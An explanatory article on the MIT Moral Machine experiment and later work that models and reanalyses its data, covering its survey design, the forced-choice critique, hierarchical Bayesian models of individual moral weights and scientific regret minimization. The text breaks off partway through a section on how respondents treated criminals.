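# Computational models and reanalyses of the MIT Moral Machine data

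## The Moral Machine experiment and its public data

The Moral Machine is a website on which people decide whom a self-driving car should spare when it cannot avoid killing someone. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) launched it on 23 June 2016, and by December 2017 it had collected almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The researchers published the worldwide results in *Nature* in 2018 and released the answers. Some researchers have since used the data to fit mathematical models that estimate how much weight a person gives to youth, the number of lives or the law, and then predict that person's choices. Others have rerun the original analysis to check whether its conclusions hold, focusing on its grouping of countries into three clusters and its reliance on people who chose to take part.

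### What respondents saw

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) describes a task in which a car's brakes suddenly fail. The car can stay on course or swerve, and the respondent sees a picture of each outcome. In one of the paper's examples, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against a "do not cross" signal. Swerving kills the car's three passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. The respondent makes a forced choice by clicking on one of the two pictures, with no button for treating both groups equally or declining to choose between them.

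Each side of a dilemma has one to five characters, drawn from twenty types: ordinary, elderly and large men and women; male and female athletes, executives and doctors; boys, girls, babies in strollers and pregnant women; and homeless people, criminals, dogs and cats. The respondent knows for certain who everyone is and who will die, which the designers admit is technologically unrealistic. A button opens a written description of the scene. Respondents who opened it showed stronger preferences than those who relied on the icons, so Awad and colleagues think their main results may understate the effects.

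The website presents dilemmas in sessions of thirteen. One is entirely random, and the other twelve consist of two on each of six attributes: sex, age, fitness, social status, species and number. The program that generates these twelve is designed to isolate the attribute in question. For a dilemma about age, it pairs characters of the same sex one for one, so a girl on one side is matched with a woman or an elderly woman on the other. For a dilemma about number, it puts the same group on both sides and adds characters to one of them.

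Three further attributes vary at random in every dilemma: which group dies if the car does nothing, whether both groups are pedestrians or one is in the car, and the crossing signal. The signal, which applies only to pedestrians, may be absent or may show that a group is crossing legally or illegally.

These rules allow about 26 million different dilemmas, not counting the random ones, and the answers cover them very unevenly. Dilemmas about sex use only 791 combinations of characters, whereas dilemmas about number use 1,168,629. Including variations in signals, positions and other features, there are some 21 million possible dilemmas about number. The website gathered roughly six million answers to these, so most of them never came up. Predictions therefore have to be based on a dilemma's features, because there are usually no earlier answers to the same dilemma.

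At the end of a session, the website shows respondents a summary of their choices and compares them with everyone else's. Respondents can share the summary or start another session. The designers meant this to be fun. According to *Inside the Moral Machine*, an account of how they built the site, they modelled it on personality quizzes and designed it to encourage sharing. This attracted millions of people, but they were not a random sample.

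### From answers to average effects

Six attributes with their own dilemmas and three that vary throughout give nine preferences to measure. For each one Awad and colleagues calculated an average marginal component effect (AMCE), a statistic from survey research. It is the difference between the probability that respondents spare characters with an attribute and the probability that they spare characters with its opposite, averaged over all the other attributes. For age:

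AMCE = Σ P(r) × [S(young, r) − S(old, r)]

Here *r* runs over the combinations of the other attributes, P(r) is the weight of each combination, and S is the share of groups that respondents spared.

Suppose that 200 answers concern age. In 100 of them the younger group dies if the car stays on course, and respondents spare the young 70 times. In the other 100 the younger group dies if the car swerves, and respondents spare the young 80 times. The differences are 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40 and 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. With equal weights, the AMCE is 0.50.

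The worldwide figure for age was 0.49. Since one group always lives and the other always dies, this means that respondents spared the younger group about 75 per cent of the time. It does not mean that 49 per cent of them did so. At the other end of the scale, the AMCE for staying on course over swerving was 0.06, or about 53 choices against 47. The nine preferences, from strongest to weakest, were:

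| Attribute | Respondents tended to spare | Over |
|---|---|---|
| Species | humans | pets |
| Number | more characters | fewer characters |
| Age (0.49) | the younger | the older |
| Law | pedestrians crossing legally | pedestrians crossing illegally |
| Status | executives | homeless people |
| Fitness | the fit | the large |
| Sex | women and girls | men and boys |
| Place | pedestrians | passengers |
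| Intervention (0.06) | those who die if the car swerves | those who die if it stays |

The random dilemmas gave a separate ranking of single characters, in which criminals ranked below dogs. Respondents were 15 percentage points more likely to spare a girl than an adult man or woman, and 16 points less likely to spare a cat.

The order of the nine effects depends partly on the design. In the main analysis, a dilemma about sex always sets males against females. The designers later added a few dilemmas with similar groups on both sides but left them out of the results. Awad and colleagues expect that giving such dilemmas equal weight would halve the effects for species, age, status, fitness and sex, leave the effect for number unchanged, and raise those for law, place and intervention. The AMCE of 0.49 for age therefore measures how people chose when the two groups differed in age.

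An AMCE also averages over people. The same 0.49 would result if every respondent spared the young three times in four, or if three quarters of respondents always did and the rest never did. The difference matters to a policymaker, but detecting it requires estimates for individuals, and a single session gives only thirteen answers.

### What the released files contain

The data and analysis code are on the Open Science Framework, a public repository for research. Awad and colleagues state that others may use the data, at both the individual level (with anonymous identifiers) and the country level, to replicate the paper or answer new research questions. They listed no restrictions on availability in *Nature*'s reporting form.

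*Data and code on the Moral Machine experiment on large language models* (2023) provides a usable guide to the columns. It comes from a later project that put Moral Machine dilemmas to chatbots and kept the original file layout. Each row holds one outcome, so a dilemma has two rows with a shared identifier. Of the 41 columns, twenty count the characters of each type. The rest include the respondent, the session, the dilemma's place in the session, the signal, the respondent's country and device, and whether the group in that row are passengers. A column called "Saved" records the decision by whether that group was spared. This is the reverse of the screen, where respondents clicked on the outcome they chose, and so on the group that would die.

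In the guide's worked example, the car carries a baby, a female athlete, a female doctor and a cat. The same four types and a male athlete are crossing the road legally. The respondent made the car swerve, killing the five to spare the four. One such answer may have little effect on an average across many respondents, but anyone modelling a single person has to decide whether it reflects a principle, such as protecting passengers, or a slip.

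From October 2016, four months after launch, the website also offered an optional survey of age, sex, income, education, politics and religion. Awad and colleagues used it to show that none of these traits reversed any preference. Most respondents have no survey data.

Other gaps are more technical. The designers used internet addresses to work out each respondent's country but did not release the addresses. They identified respondents by browser fingerprint, the combination of settings that distinguishes a device, so a person who played on a phone and then on a laptop probably counts as two. In the early months they forgot to store the type of each dilemma and had to reconstruct it from the characters, so a random dilemma can be labeled "age" by accident. They also filtered out some rows, which left other rows without their partner.

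### How many respondents, and which ones

Published counts of the experiment's respondents differ. The reporting form for the *Nature* paper gives 2.3 million, while Kuilman, Andriamahery and colleagues (2023), in *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences*, give 1.3 million for the same experiment without explaining the figure. Counting rules may account for some of the gap, since Awad and colleagues note that the total falls below 2.3 million when only each respondent's first complete session is counted. Counts for the survey also differ, presumably because some people answered only part of it. The *Nature* article reports that 492,921 people completed the survey, and the form reports 586,000 respondents with demographic information.

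Researchers change the sample far more than this when they filter the files. Kuilman and colleagues, who used the answers to test voting rules for machines, kept respondents who had answered all thirteen dilemmas and dropped anyone who had answered more than once. That left 51,122 people, about 4 per cent of their total. The drop is surprisingly steep, given that the reporting form lists 2.86 million completed sessions. Rows missing from the public file may have made many complete sessions look incomplete, but Kuilman and colleagues do not explain the loss.

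In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) kept only respondents with between 100 and 500 responses, so that they could estimate each person's preferences separately. They also screened out bots. Their table reports an average of 69 comparisons per person. That fits the filter only if a "response" is a row in the file, with two rows per dilemma, which makes the minimum 50 dilemmas, or about four sessions. On either reading, these respondents came back for several sessions. Kuilman and colleagues would have excluded them, so the two papers have no respondents in common even though they cite the same dataset.

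Repeated sessions may have little effect on worldwide averages. The nine effects kept the same direction and order when Awad and colleagues used only first complete sessions, or only sessions that ended in the survey. Estimates for individuals are more likely to be affected, because someone on a fifth session has already seen several summaries comparing them with other people and may have adjusted their answers.

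### Does forced choice create the preference it measures?

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that the question itself is flawed, which filtering cannot fix. A respondent who thinks a car should ignore sex cannot say so on the website. Every answer to a dilemma about men and women spares one or the other, and the analysis then yields a preference between them.

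To test this, Bigman and Gray recruited 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, in samples that roughly matched each population by age, sex and ethnicity. They asked about general policy, one feature at a time. Half the design copied the Moral Machine and forced a choice, such as whether cars should kill men to save women or kill women to save men. The other half added the option of treating the lives of both groups equally. The forced version closely reproduced the Moral Machine's results, with 87.7 per cent choosing to save women. When equal treatment was available, 97.9 per cent chose it.

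The third option did not mention killing, which might have been why people chose it. In a second study, with 843 Americans, Bigman and Gray reworded it so that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for sex (92.6 per cent), fitness (88.8) and status (84.7), but 53.1 per cent now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law. In a third study, 993 participants chose which car to allow on the road, and 89.9 per cent preferred one that considered only the situation, such as how many people would die, over one that also considered who they were.

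The Moral Machine's designers responded in the same issue of *Nature* with *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020). They accepted that their respondents could not state a wish for equality, but argued that they could still act on it. Every dilemma varies several things at once, so a person who wants age ignored can decide by the signal or by the car's course. Had millions done so, the AMCE for age would have been close to zero. The designers also objected to the wording "treat equally", which sounds better than "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" but describes the same policy. In the second study, less flattering wording cut the share choosing equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

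Their main evidence was unpublished data from the website. After a session, respondents who agreed to help further saw nine sliders, one for each preference, and could set any of them to the midpoint to value both sides equally. At least one slider was moved by 585,531 people, more than 99 per cent of those who saw the page. Most positions still leaned towards humans, larger numbers, the young and the law-abiding. For sex, fitness, passengers against pedestrians, and intervention, the most common position was the midpoint. The slider answers clearly conflicted with the dilemma answers only on status, where respondents had favoured executives over homeless people in the dilemmas but asked for equal treatment on the slider.

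The sliders were also not a neutral test, because each one started at a position that the website had estimated from the respondent's own forced choices, and someone who nudges a slider may well stop near where it began. Counting only the sliders that people moved, as Awad and colleagues also did, removes only part of this problem.

Still, the two methods disagree less than the exchange suggests. Both find that equal treatment is the most common answer for sex, fitness and status, and both find a real preference for saving more lives. On the law, the results of Bigman and Gray's second study are close to those from the sliders. The methods differ on age. About 80 per cent of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted children and elderly people treated equally, while the slider positions clearly favoured the young, and neither side's data resolve this difference. The objection is strongest for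 status, where the designers' own respondents rejected the preference their choices implied. A model trained on the released answers will still learn that preference.

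## Inferring one person's moral weights from a few answers

In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), including several of the Moral Machine's designers, present a model that gives each respondent eighteen moral weights. The thirteen answers in a session cannot determine all eighteen, because many different sets of weights would lead to the same choices. Their hierarchical Bayesian model therefore estimates each respondent's weights together with those of the respondent's group. Where a person's own answers leave a weight uncertain, the model uses the group's answers to estimate it provisionally.

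### A theory of how children learn morals

The approach comes from developmental psychology. In *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017) asked how a child who watches a few adults make a few choices learns to judge situations that nobody in the family has faced. Copying the adults' behaviour would not be enough, so they proposed that the child infers how much weight adults place on a few abstract principles: concern for oneself, for kin, for one's own group, for people in general, for people one exchanges favours with, and for members of a wider cooperative community.

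In their mathematics, a person's utility mixes that person's own welfare with the welfare of others:

U(i) = (1 − γ) × R(i) + γ × Σ α(i, j) × R(j)

R is welfare, γ is the share of concern that goes to other people, and α(i, j) is how much person *i* values person *j*. This value is the sum of the weights of the principles that link the two people, plus a remainder for anything the principles miss. A learner who has worked out that an adult favours kin can then predict how the adult will treat their cousin, even if the learner has never met the cousin.

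Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also assumed that individuals' weights scatter around a group norm, and that the learner infers the norm and the individual weights at the same time. They simulated twenty people in two groups, with a learner that mostly observed relatives and members of its own group. The learner soon estimated those people's weights well but stayed unsure about the other group. The theory also proposes that learners set their own values by moving towards the values of people they care about and by adjusting their principles to fit their feelings for particular individuals. All this shows that the method could work, but not that children use it. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues describe their exact mathematical forms as "at most provisional commitments".

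Kim and colleagues kept the earlier model's inference but dropped much of the rest. Characters on the website are strangers to the respondent, so the new model leaves out kinship and favours and assigns weights to attributes such as age and occupation. It doesn't describe how people acquire values. It also no longer accounts separately for other influences on a choice, so any that the eighteen features miss must either look like noise or distort the weights.

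### From a picture to a probability

The model first turns each outcome into a character vector, a list of 24 counts that describes who survives. Twenty entries count the survivors of each character type, so if two elderly men survive, the entry for elderly men is 2. The other four record circumstances, such as how many survivors were crossing against the signal.

An 18-by-24 matrix of zeros and ones then converts characters into abstract features. Each row is a feature and each column is a character, with a 1 wherever the character has the feature, so a female doctor adds to the counts for both "female" and "doctor". *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning* (Wiedeman, Wang and Kruger, 2020), which later tested the model, lists the features as intervene, male, female, young, old, infancy, pregnancy, large, fit, executive, doctor, homeless, criminal, human, non-human, passenger, legal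 and illegal. The conversion reduces the number of weights from 24 to 18. More usefully, it lets an answer about a girl inform a prediction about a boy, because both count as young.

The utility of an outcome is the sum of its feature counts, each multiplied by the respondent's weight for that feature. The difference between the two utilities gives the probability that the respondent makes the car swerve:

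P(swerve) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(swerve) − u(stay)))

This S-shaped curve is called a sigmoid. Equal utilities give a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Under this model, even a respondent with firm preferences sometimes chooses the option with lower utility, so one odd answer does not force a large change in the estimated weights.

Take an invented respondent and a dilemma in which swerving saves a girl and a woman while staying on course saves two elderly men. Only six of the eighteen features matter here:

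| Feature | Weight | Swerve: a girl and a woman | Stay: two elderly men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Young | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Old | −0.3 | 0 | 2 |
| Female | 0.2 | 2 | 0 |
| Male | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Intervene | −0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| **Utility** | | **2.0** | **0.4** |

Swerving is worth 1.0 + 0.8 + 0.4 − 0.2 = 2.0, and staying is worth 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4. The difference of 1.6 gives a probability of about 0.83 that this respondent swerves.

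*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) notes that the formula treats respondents as deciding the way utilitarians would, by adding up value. The paper criticises how the results are used, because the inferred utilities are at best rough indicators of utilitarian value and don't settle whether a machine that follows them is moral. As a description of how people choose, the formula can also fit someone who follows a simple rule. If a person refuses ever to swerve, the formula can give "intervene" a weight so negative that nothing else in a dilemma with at most five characters on a side will outweigh it. Conditional judgments are harder to represent. A respondent might favour children only if they are crossing legally, or care about age only when the two groups differ in nothing else, and no single weight on "young" can express either. Such conditions seem to matter, since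 *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019) found that a choice model predicted the real answers nearly as well as a neural network once it included the type of comparison, such as old against young.

### Borrowing from the group

Everything so far would apply to one person studied alone. The group comes in through the prior. Kim and colleagues assume that each respondent's weights come from a normal distribution, the bell curve, centred on the group norm:

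w(i) ~ Normal(w(g), Σ(g))

Here w(i) is the respondent's set of eighteen weights, w(g) is the group norm, and Σ(g) is a covariance matrix, a table of how members of the group differ. Its diagonal holds the variance of each weight, which is large when members disagree about that feature. The other cells show which weights rise and fall together. If people who value babies highly also tend to value pregnant women highly, the model can raise its estimate of a respondent's weight on pregnancy after the respondent saves a baby. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues had left out such correlations for simplicity.

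A second invented example, with a single weight, shows how strongly the group can pull. Suppose the group norm for youth is 0.8, with a variance of 0.25 among members. One respondent's few answers, taken alone, suggest a weight of −0.2, but with so few answers that estimate has a variance of 1. The combined estimate weights each number by the inverse of its variance:

(0.8 / 0.25 − 0.2 / 1) / (1 / 0.25 + 1 / 1) = 3.0 / 5 = 0.6

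The respondent's own answers leaned slightly against the young, yet the combined estimate is that this person favours them. More answers would reduce the group's influence on the estimate. If they leaned the same way and cut the variance of the respondent's own estimate to 0.1, the combined estimate would fall to about 0.09. The group would also have less influence if its members differed more. With a variance of 4 among them, the original few answers would give a combined estimate of exactly 0.

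In practice nobody knows the norm or the covariance in advance, so the model has to infer them along with the individual weights. Bayes' rule combines the pieces into a posterior, the probability of each possible set of values once the answers are in:

P(w, w(g), Σ(g) | answers) ∝ P(answers | w) × P(w | w(g), Σ(g)) × P(w(g)) × P(Σ(g))

The first factor on the right is the product of the sigmoid probabilities of all the choices respondents made. The second is the bell curve around the norm. The last two are priors for the norm and the covariance matrix. For the norm, Kim and colleagues use a normal distribution centred on zero with the same covariance as the respondents. This is equivalent to adding one imaginary member whose weights are all zero, which shrinks the norm by a fifth or more in a group of four but hardly changes it in a group of 128.

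The prior for the covariance matrix is more of a problem. Kim and colleagues use the LKJ (Lewandowski-Kurowicka-Joe) distribution and set its one parameter, η, to 2, which mildly favours weak correlations. This distribution covers only correlations, and the paper gives no prior for the variances, which a covariance matrix also needs. Sivill (2019), in *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments*, describes Kim and colleagues as having used a narrow normal distribution for the standard deviations (the square roots of the variances). If that is right, they assumed that members of a group are fairly alike, which strengthens the pull towards the norm. Anyone rebuilding the model from the paper alone would have to guess the prior for the variances, and in the invented example above that choice moves the estimate from 0.6 to 0.

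Kim and colleagues illustrated the model by fitting it to 1,287 answers from 99 randomly sampled Danish respondents. They plotted the inferred Danish norm, the covariance matrix and the weights of three individuals, which differed. Nobody knows those three people's true weights, so the plots cannot show whether the estimates are right. The model also works with other groups, such as a culture or a region, whereas *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) fits one set of weights to each country and does not estimate weights for individuals.

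### How well the model predicts choices

A model's predictions are easier to check than the weights it infers. Kim and colleagues randomly selected 10,000 respondents who had completed at least one session and kept only each person's first thirteen answers, which came before any summary could influence them. They then drew samples of 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 respondents, trained the model on each sampled respondent's first eight answers, and used it to predict the remaining five.

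They compared it with three simpler models:

| Model | Weights attach to | Whose weights | Learns from other respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character model | 24 characters and circumstances | one set for everyone | yes |
| Feature model | 18 abstract features | one set for everyone | yes |
| Isolated model | 18 abstract features | one set per respondent | no |
| Hierarchical model | 18 abstract features | one set per respondent, around a norm | yes |

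The hierarchical model's accuracy rose steadily as the sample grew, and the character and feature models also improved. The isolated model did not, because extra respondents provide no information it can use about the person whose answers it is predicting.

Kim and colleagues attribute the feature model's lead over the character model to abstraction, the hierarchical model's lead over the feature model to individual weights, and the hierarchical model's lead over the isolated model to the group. Only the first comparison isolates one factor reasonably well. The hierarchical model differs from the feature model in having individual weights, a norm and correlations, and from the isolated model in having both the norm and the correlations. They did not include a version with a norm but no correlations, which would have separated the effects of those two.

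Kim and colleagues also formed the "group" in this test from a small random sample of the website's users, regardless of country. The gain from pooling therefore shows that strangers' answers help predict one another. It is not evidence that countries or cultures have distinct norms, because they never compared a respondent's compatriots with a random sample of the same size.

The other test used response times. If the model has the right weights, people should find a dilemma harder, and take longer over it, when the two outcomes have nearly equal utility. Kim and colleagues took 22,451 judgments from 1,727 respondents in the United States and discarded any that took more than two minutes, since people could step away mid-session. They defined certainty as the distance between the predicted probability of swerving and 0.5. Respondents answered faster, on average, when certainty was higher.

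This is a useful check because the model did not use response times to estimate the weights. But any model that roughly ranks dilemmas from easy to hard would produce the same pattern, whether or not people add up values as the formula does. The comparison also does not account for reading time, and a crowded picture takes longer to take in than one with two characters.

Two later versions of the work gave the timing result more prominence. Kim and colleagues published the paper in the proceedings of AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society. Its new abstract presents the model as a way to build "moral autonomous vehicles" and lists predicting the difficulty of dilemmas among the model's achievements. Kim's 2018 MIT master's thesis, *A computational model of moral learning for autonomous vehicles*, goes further and treats response time as a third route to fast learning, alongside abstraction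 and the relation between individuals and society. A quick answer suggests a large difference in value between the two sides, so timing can add information beyond which side the person chose. The thesis proposes two Bayesian models to express these mechanisms.

*Hierarchical Drift-Diffusion Model for Moral Dilemma*, by Kim, Pescetelli and colleagues, treats a choice and the time it takes as the result of one process. In a drift-diffusion model, evidence for one side or the other accumulates unevenly until it reaches a threshold, and the person then decides. Here, the weighted moral features determine how the evidence accumulates. The researchers trained the model on 6,500 decisions by 500 respondents and report that it predicted both choices and reaction times.

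### Do moral weights follow a bell curve?

When eighteen weights are estimated from eight answers, the estimates depend heavily on the shape of the prior. A normal distribution implies that most people are close to the norm and that extreme views are rare. Sivill doubts that anyone knows enough about morality to assume this, and suspects that Kim and colleagues chose their priors mainly for convenience.

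Sivill also distrusted the Moral Machine's game-like format, so she refitted the model to data from a German laboratory study by Faulhaber and colleagues. Participants drove a virtual-reality car at 36 miles per hour and had to choose between two lanes when figures blocked both. The figures were all male and included a boy, an old man and a kneeling man, and in some trials the driver's own life was at stake. Of the 216 participants, 201 finished, each facing 24 test dilemmas. Sivill described the scenes with six features and reached 82 per cent accuracy, higher than a model with one set of weights for everyone and one that weighted every feature equally.

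Loosening the priors then improved the results. Accuracy was highest with η at 1, which treats all correlation matrices as equally likely. Sivill also replaced the narrow prior for the standard deviations with a half-Cauchy distribution, which allows for large differences between people, and the improvement was statistically significant. Sivill also tried Student-t distributions, which resemble the normal but make extreme weights more common. Combining these changes gave the best result on one split of the data, but the half-Cauchy prior alone gave the most consistent results across splits.

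The largest gain in accuracy came from using people's stated beliefs. Participants had rated general statements on a seven-point scale, including one about whether protecting oneself should come before protecting others. Sivill centred each person's prior halfway between the group norm and these stated beliefs, which raised accuracy to 85.5 per cent, though the figure varied widely between splits. Sivill takes this as support for the view that people both follow rules and weigh outcomes. But participants answered the questionnaire after driving, so some may have stated beliefs that fitted what they had just done.

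It is unclear how far these results carry over to the Moral Machine. The German study uses 24 answers to estimate six weights, while Kim and colleagues' test uses eight to estimate eighteen. A loose prior is less risky with plenty of data from each person, but with only eight answers it might let the estimates fit noise. Sivill met a related difficulty when applying the model to other kinds of dilemma, from coma patients to bear attacks. Accuracy rose as Sivill added features, up to seven, and then fell, and with eleven the calculation did not converge.

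Wiedeman and colleagues examined the same assumption with simulations. They created artificial respondents whose average weights and covariances roughly followed the Danish estimates, and had each answer thirteen random dilemmas. The weights were normally distributed in one population and increasingly skewed in five others, which had the same averages and covariances but included a minority with weights far from everyone else's. They gave the Bayesian model eight answers from each person, along with the true norm and covariance matrix, which no real researcher would have. They compared it with a neural network, which learns patterns from examples without a formula for how people choose, trained on eight answers from each of up to 2,000 other simulated people.

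The network predicted better than the Bayesian model when the weights were skewed. One likely reason is that a few extreme members drag the average away from the typical person, and the Bayesian model then pulls everyone's estimate towards a value that few people hold. In every population, even those where its prior was wrong, the Bayesian model still predicted better than a model that estimated each person's weights from their eight answers alone.

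Wiedeman and colleagues tried adjusting the network to each person using that person's own eight answers, but they found no significant improvement and dropped the step. Their final network therefore gives everyone the same prediction for the same dilemma. It can be the more accurate model without estimating any one person's moral weights, which was Kim and colleagues' aim. The simulation assumes their choice formula, so it tests the shape of the distribution but does not test whether real people choose by adding up values.

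Neither critique refits the real Moral Machine answers or tests a population split into two camps, such as one that always spares the young and one that never does. The worldwide average cannot rule out such a split. A normal distribution has a single peak, so fitting it to two camps would put the norm between them and pull the estimates for members of both towards a position that hardly anyone holds. Sivill's alternatives and the skewed populations of Wiedeman and colleagues also have a single peak.

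## What models trained on millions of answers found

Thirteen answers reveal little about one respondent, but researchers can use millions of answers to study which considerations a choice model needs. Kim and colleagues fixed their eighteen features in advance. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, started with a simpler model and used its errors to decide what to add. Their models make one prediction per dilemma for all respondents, so they give no individual weights.

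The usual ways of choosing features don't work with millions of answers. Almost any feature is statistically significant, and scores that penalise a model for extra parameters don't help because the penalty is tiny compared with the gains in fit. Trying every combination of features is also impractical, since Agrawal and colleagues count more than 11,000 three-way combinations alone.

### Why compare with a network and not with the data

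Researchers often improve a model by inspecting its largest residuals. The trouble is that in a very large dataset these may mostly be noise. Let f(x) be the true answer to dilemma x, g(x) the choice model's prediction, and y the recorded answer, which equals f(x) plus random noise with variance σ². The average squared residual is then:

E[(y − g)²] = E[(f − g)²] + σ²

The first term on the right is the model's real error, and the second is noise that no better model could remove. The few largest gaps tend to be in dilemmas where the noise was extreme, and the worst cases become more extreme as the number of dilemmas grows.

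The remedy that Agrawal and colleagues propose, scientific regret minimization, uses a neural network as a stand-in for the truth. They train the network on the answers and then look for dilemmas where the choice model departs from the network's prediction, f̂(x). "Regret" refers to errors that the choice model could have avoided, as the network shows. They call the gaps between the two models smoothed residuals:

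E[(f̂ − g)²] = E[(f − g)²] + E[2(f − g)(f̂ − f) + (f̂ − f)²]

Smoothed residuals replace the noise with the network's own error. They are the better guide when that error term is smaller than the noise variance, σ², which should eventually happen because the network's error shrinks as the training data grow. Agrawal and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation where they knew the true function, f. Nobody knows f for real answers, so they treated the dataset as large enough once the network predicted better than the choice model. That rule is convenient, but it doesn't compare the network's error with the noise.

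Agrawal and colleagues' main example is a dilemma in which a car is heading towards a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, with a dog and three cats on the other side. According to the data, 99.4 per cent of 649 respondents chose to kill the four humans. The choice model predicted 11.5 per cent and the network 16.8 per cent. Agrawal and colleagues found 44 similar dilemmas, in which between 11.3 and 25.5 per cent of respondents did so. Anyone correcting the choice model against the raw data would have started with this case and made the model worse.

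However, sampling noise cannot explain the 99.4 per cent. If the true figure were 17 per cent, the share among 649 independent people would typically vary by about 1.5 percentage points. A script or a person answering the same dilemma hundreds of times could have produced the higher figure, but Agrawal and colleagues only call the data noisy. Because the network also learns from similar dilemmas, one corrupted entry has little effect on its prediction.

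The network is less useful where the data are good. In one dilemma about age, with 5,758 answers, 52.3 per cent of respondents chose to kill the group on the left. The choice model predicted 63.5 per cent and the network 40.3 per cent. Sampling error is below one point with that many answers, so unless these data are also corrupted, the network was slightly less accurate than the choice model it was meant to correct.

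### Four rounds of corrections

Agrawal and colleagues used the 15,226,477 decisions in which an empty car threatens two groups of pedestrians. They trained each model on about 80 per cent of the dilemmas and tested it on the rest, so no test dilemma appeared in training.

They began with three choice models. The utilitarian model gives each of the twenty character types a value and adds up the values on each side. The deontological model ignores who the characters are and applies two rules: one penalises a side if saving it requires the car to swerve, and the other penalises a side that is crossing illegally. The hybrid model adds the two together:

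v(side) = Σ u(i) × n(i) + Σ λ(m) × f(m)

Here u(i) is the value of character type *i*, n(i) is the number of such characters, λ(m) is the strength of rule *m*, and f(m) is 1 if the rule applies and 0 otherwise. The same S-shaped curve that Kim and colleagues used converts the difference in value between the two sides into a probability. The neural network received the same information as the hybrid model but could combine it in any way. It had over three thousand parameters, compared with the hybrid's 22.

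| Model | Accuracy on test dilemmas (%) |
|---|---|
| Deontological | 63.0 |
| Utilitarian | 71.9 |
| Hybrid | 75.6 |
| Round 1: six types of comparison | 76.0 |
| Round 2: further types of comparison | 76.4 |
| Round 3: two-way combinations | 76.4 |
| Round 4: three-way combinations | 76.8 |
| Neural network | 76.8 |

In the first round, the largest smoothed residuals came from dilemmas with a human crossing illegally in the car's path and an animal crossing legally on the other side. Most respondents saved the human. The hybrid model often predicted the opposite, because its penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally together outweighed the difference between the values it gave the human and the animal. Agrawal and colleagues therefore added a rule that favours humans whenever the choice is between humans and animals. They added a similar rule favouring the young over the old after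 finding another cluster of errors.

These were two of the six attributes the website's designers had deliberately varied, and Agrawal and colleagues added the other four. In later rounds, they separated pregnant women and doctors from other humans, divided age into finer comparisons, and let each rule depend on the signal and the car's course. They stopped when the choice model came closest to the network. The network kept a very slight lead on a second measure, of how well a model ranks its predictions.

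For comparison, Agrawal and colleagues gave an automatic statistical method the hybrid model's features plus their two- and three-way combinations, and had it discard any whose weight might be zero. The method kept 181 of 1,562 features and reached 75.8 per cent, slightly below the first round of corrections. One reason is that recognising a dilemma as humans against animals means checking every character on both sides, which the researchers count as at least a twenty-way combination. But they also had an advantage over the automatic method because they knew how the website generated its dilemmas.

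The final model is described as "entirely interpretable". It lists every feature and weight, but there are about 210 of them, and they overlap so much that a single weight can be misleading. For instance, a dog's value (0.333) is almost the same as a man's (0.339), because a separate rule for humans against animals accounts for most of the preference for the man. A reader has to add up all the weights that apply to a particular dilemma to see what the model implies about dogs and men.

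Few researchers have taken up the method. In *Automated scientific minimization of regret*, Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025) attribute this to the amount of data it requires and the need to look for patterns by hand, which they call the "method of staring". Their version replaces the specially trained network with Centaur, an existing model trained on many psychology experiments, and uses a language model to rewrite the choice model's code. They tested it on choices between products rated by experts, where the best model it produced fitted slightly better than Centaur. They did not test it on moral dilemmas. Agrawal and colleagues had defended the manual step as a way to keep out features that predict well but mean nothing.

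### How much better could a model do?

Agrawal and colleagues also give an "empirical upper bound" of 80.4 per cent, which is how often individual answers matched the majority choice in the same dilemma. The figure is well below 100 per cent because people disagree, and a single prediction per dilemma must be wrong about the minority.

This accuracy, unlike the others, is an in-sample figure, because the lookup is scored on the same answers it uses to make its predictions. It always scores 100 per cent on a dilemma with only one answer. If three people answer a dilemma over which people are evenly split, at least two must agree, so the lookup gets two or three of the three answers right, or 75 per cent on average. No method could predict new answers to that dilemma more than half the time. The true ceiling is therefore probably below 80.4 per cent, and the network may be closer to it than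 the 3.6-point gap suggests.

The ceiling also applies only to models that predict the same choice for everyone. A model that estimates each person's weights, as Kim and colleagues' does, can correctly predict the choices of people who disagree with each other.

### Three effects and their tests

The residuals suggested three patterns that the simple models had missed. Because a search through millions of answers can turn up patterns by chance, Agrawal and colleagues preregistered their predictions, recording them before collecting new data. They recruited 2,086 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person saw 28 dilemmas, 14 of which tested the predictions.

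The first pattern concerns criminals. The rule favouring humans over animals improved the model overall but made it worse when the only human was a criminal. In the new experiment, participants chose between a dog and either a criminal, a homeless man, an old man or an ordinary man. They saved criminals 11 to 28 per cent less often than the others in relative terms, or about 9 to 24 percentage points less. For example, when the car was heading towards a human who was crossing legally, participants saved criminals 65 per cent of the time and homeless men 88 per cent. All eighteen comparisons were statistically significant.

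Agrawal and colleagues call this dehumanization and argue that people deny criminals a protection they give other humans. The experiment confirms that criminals fare worse, but people would give the same answers if they simply placed a low value on criminals. The results were also milder than on the website, where respondents more often saved the dog over the criminal in three of the six conditions. Participants in the experiment favored the criminal in all six.

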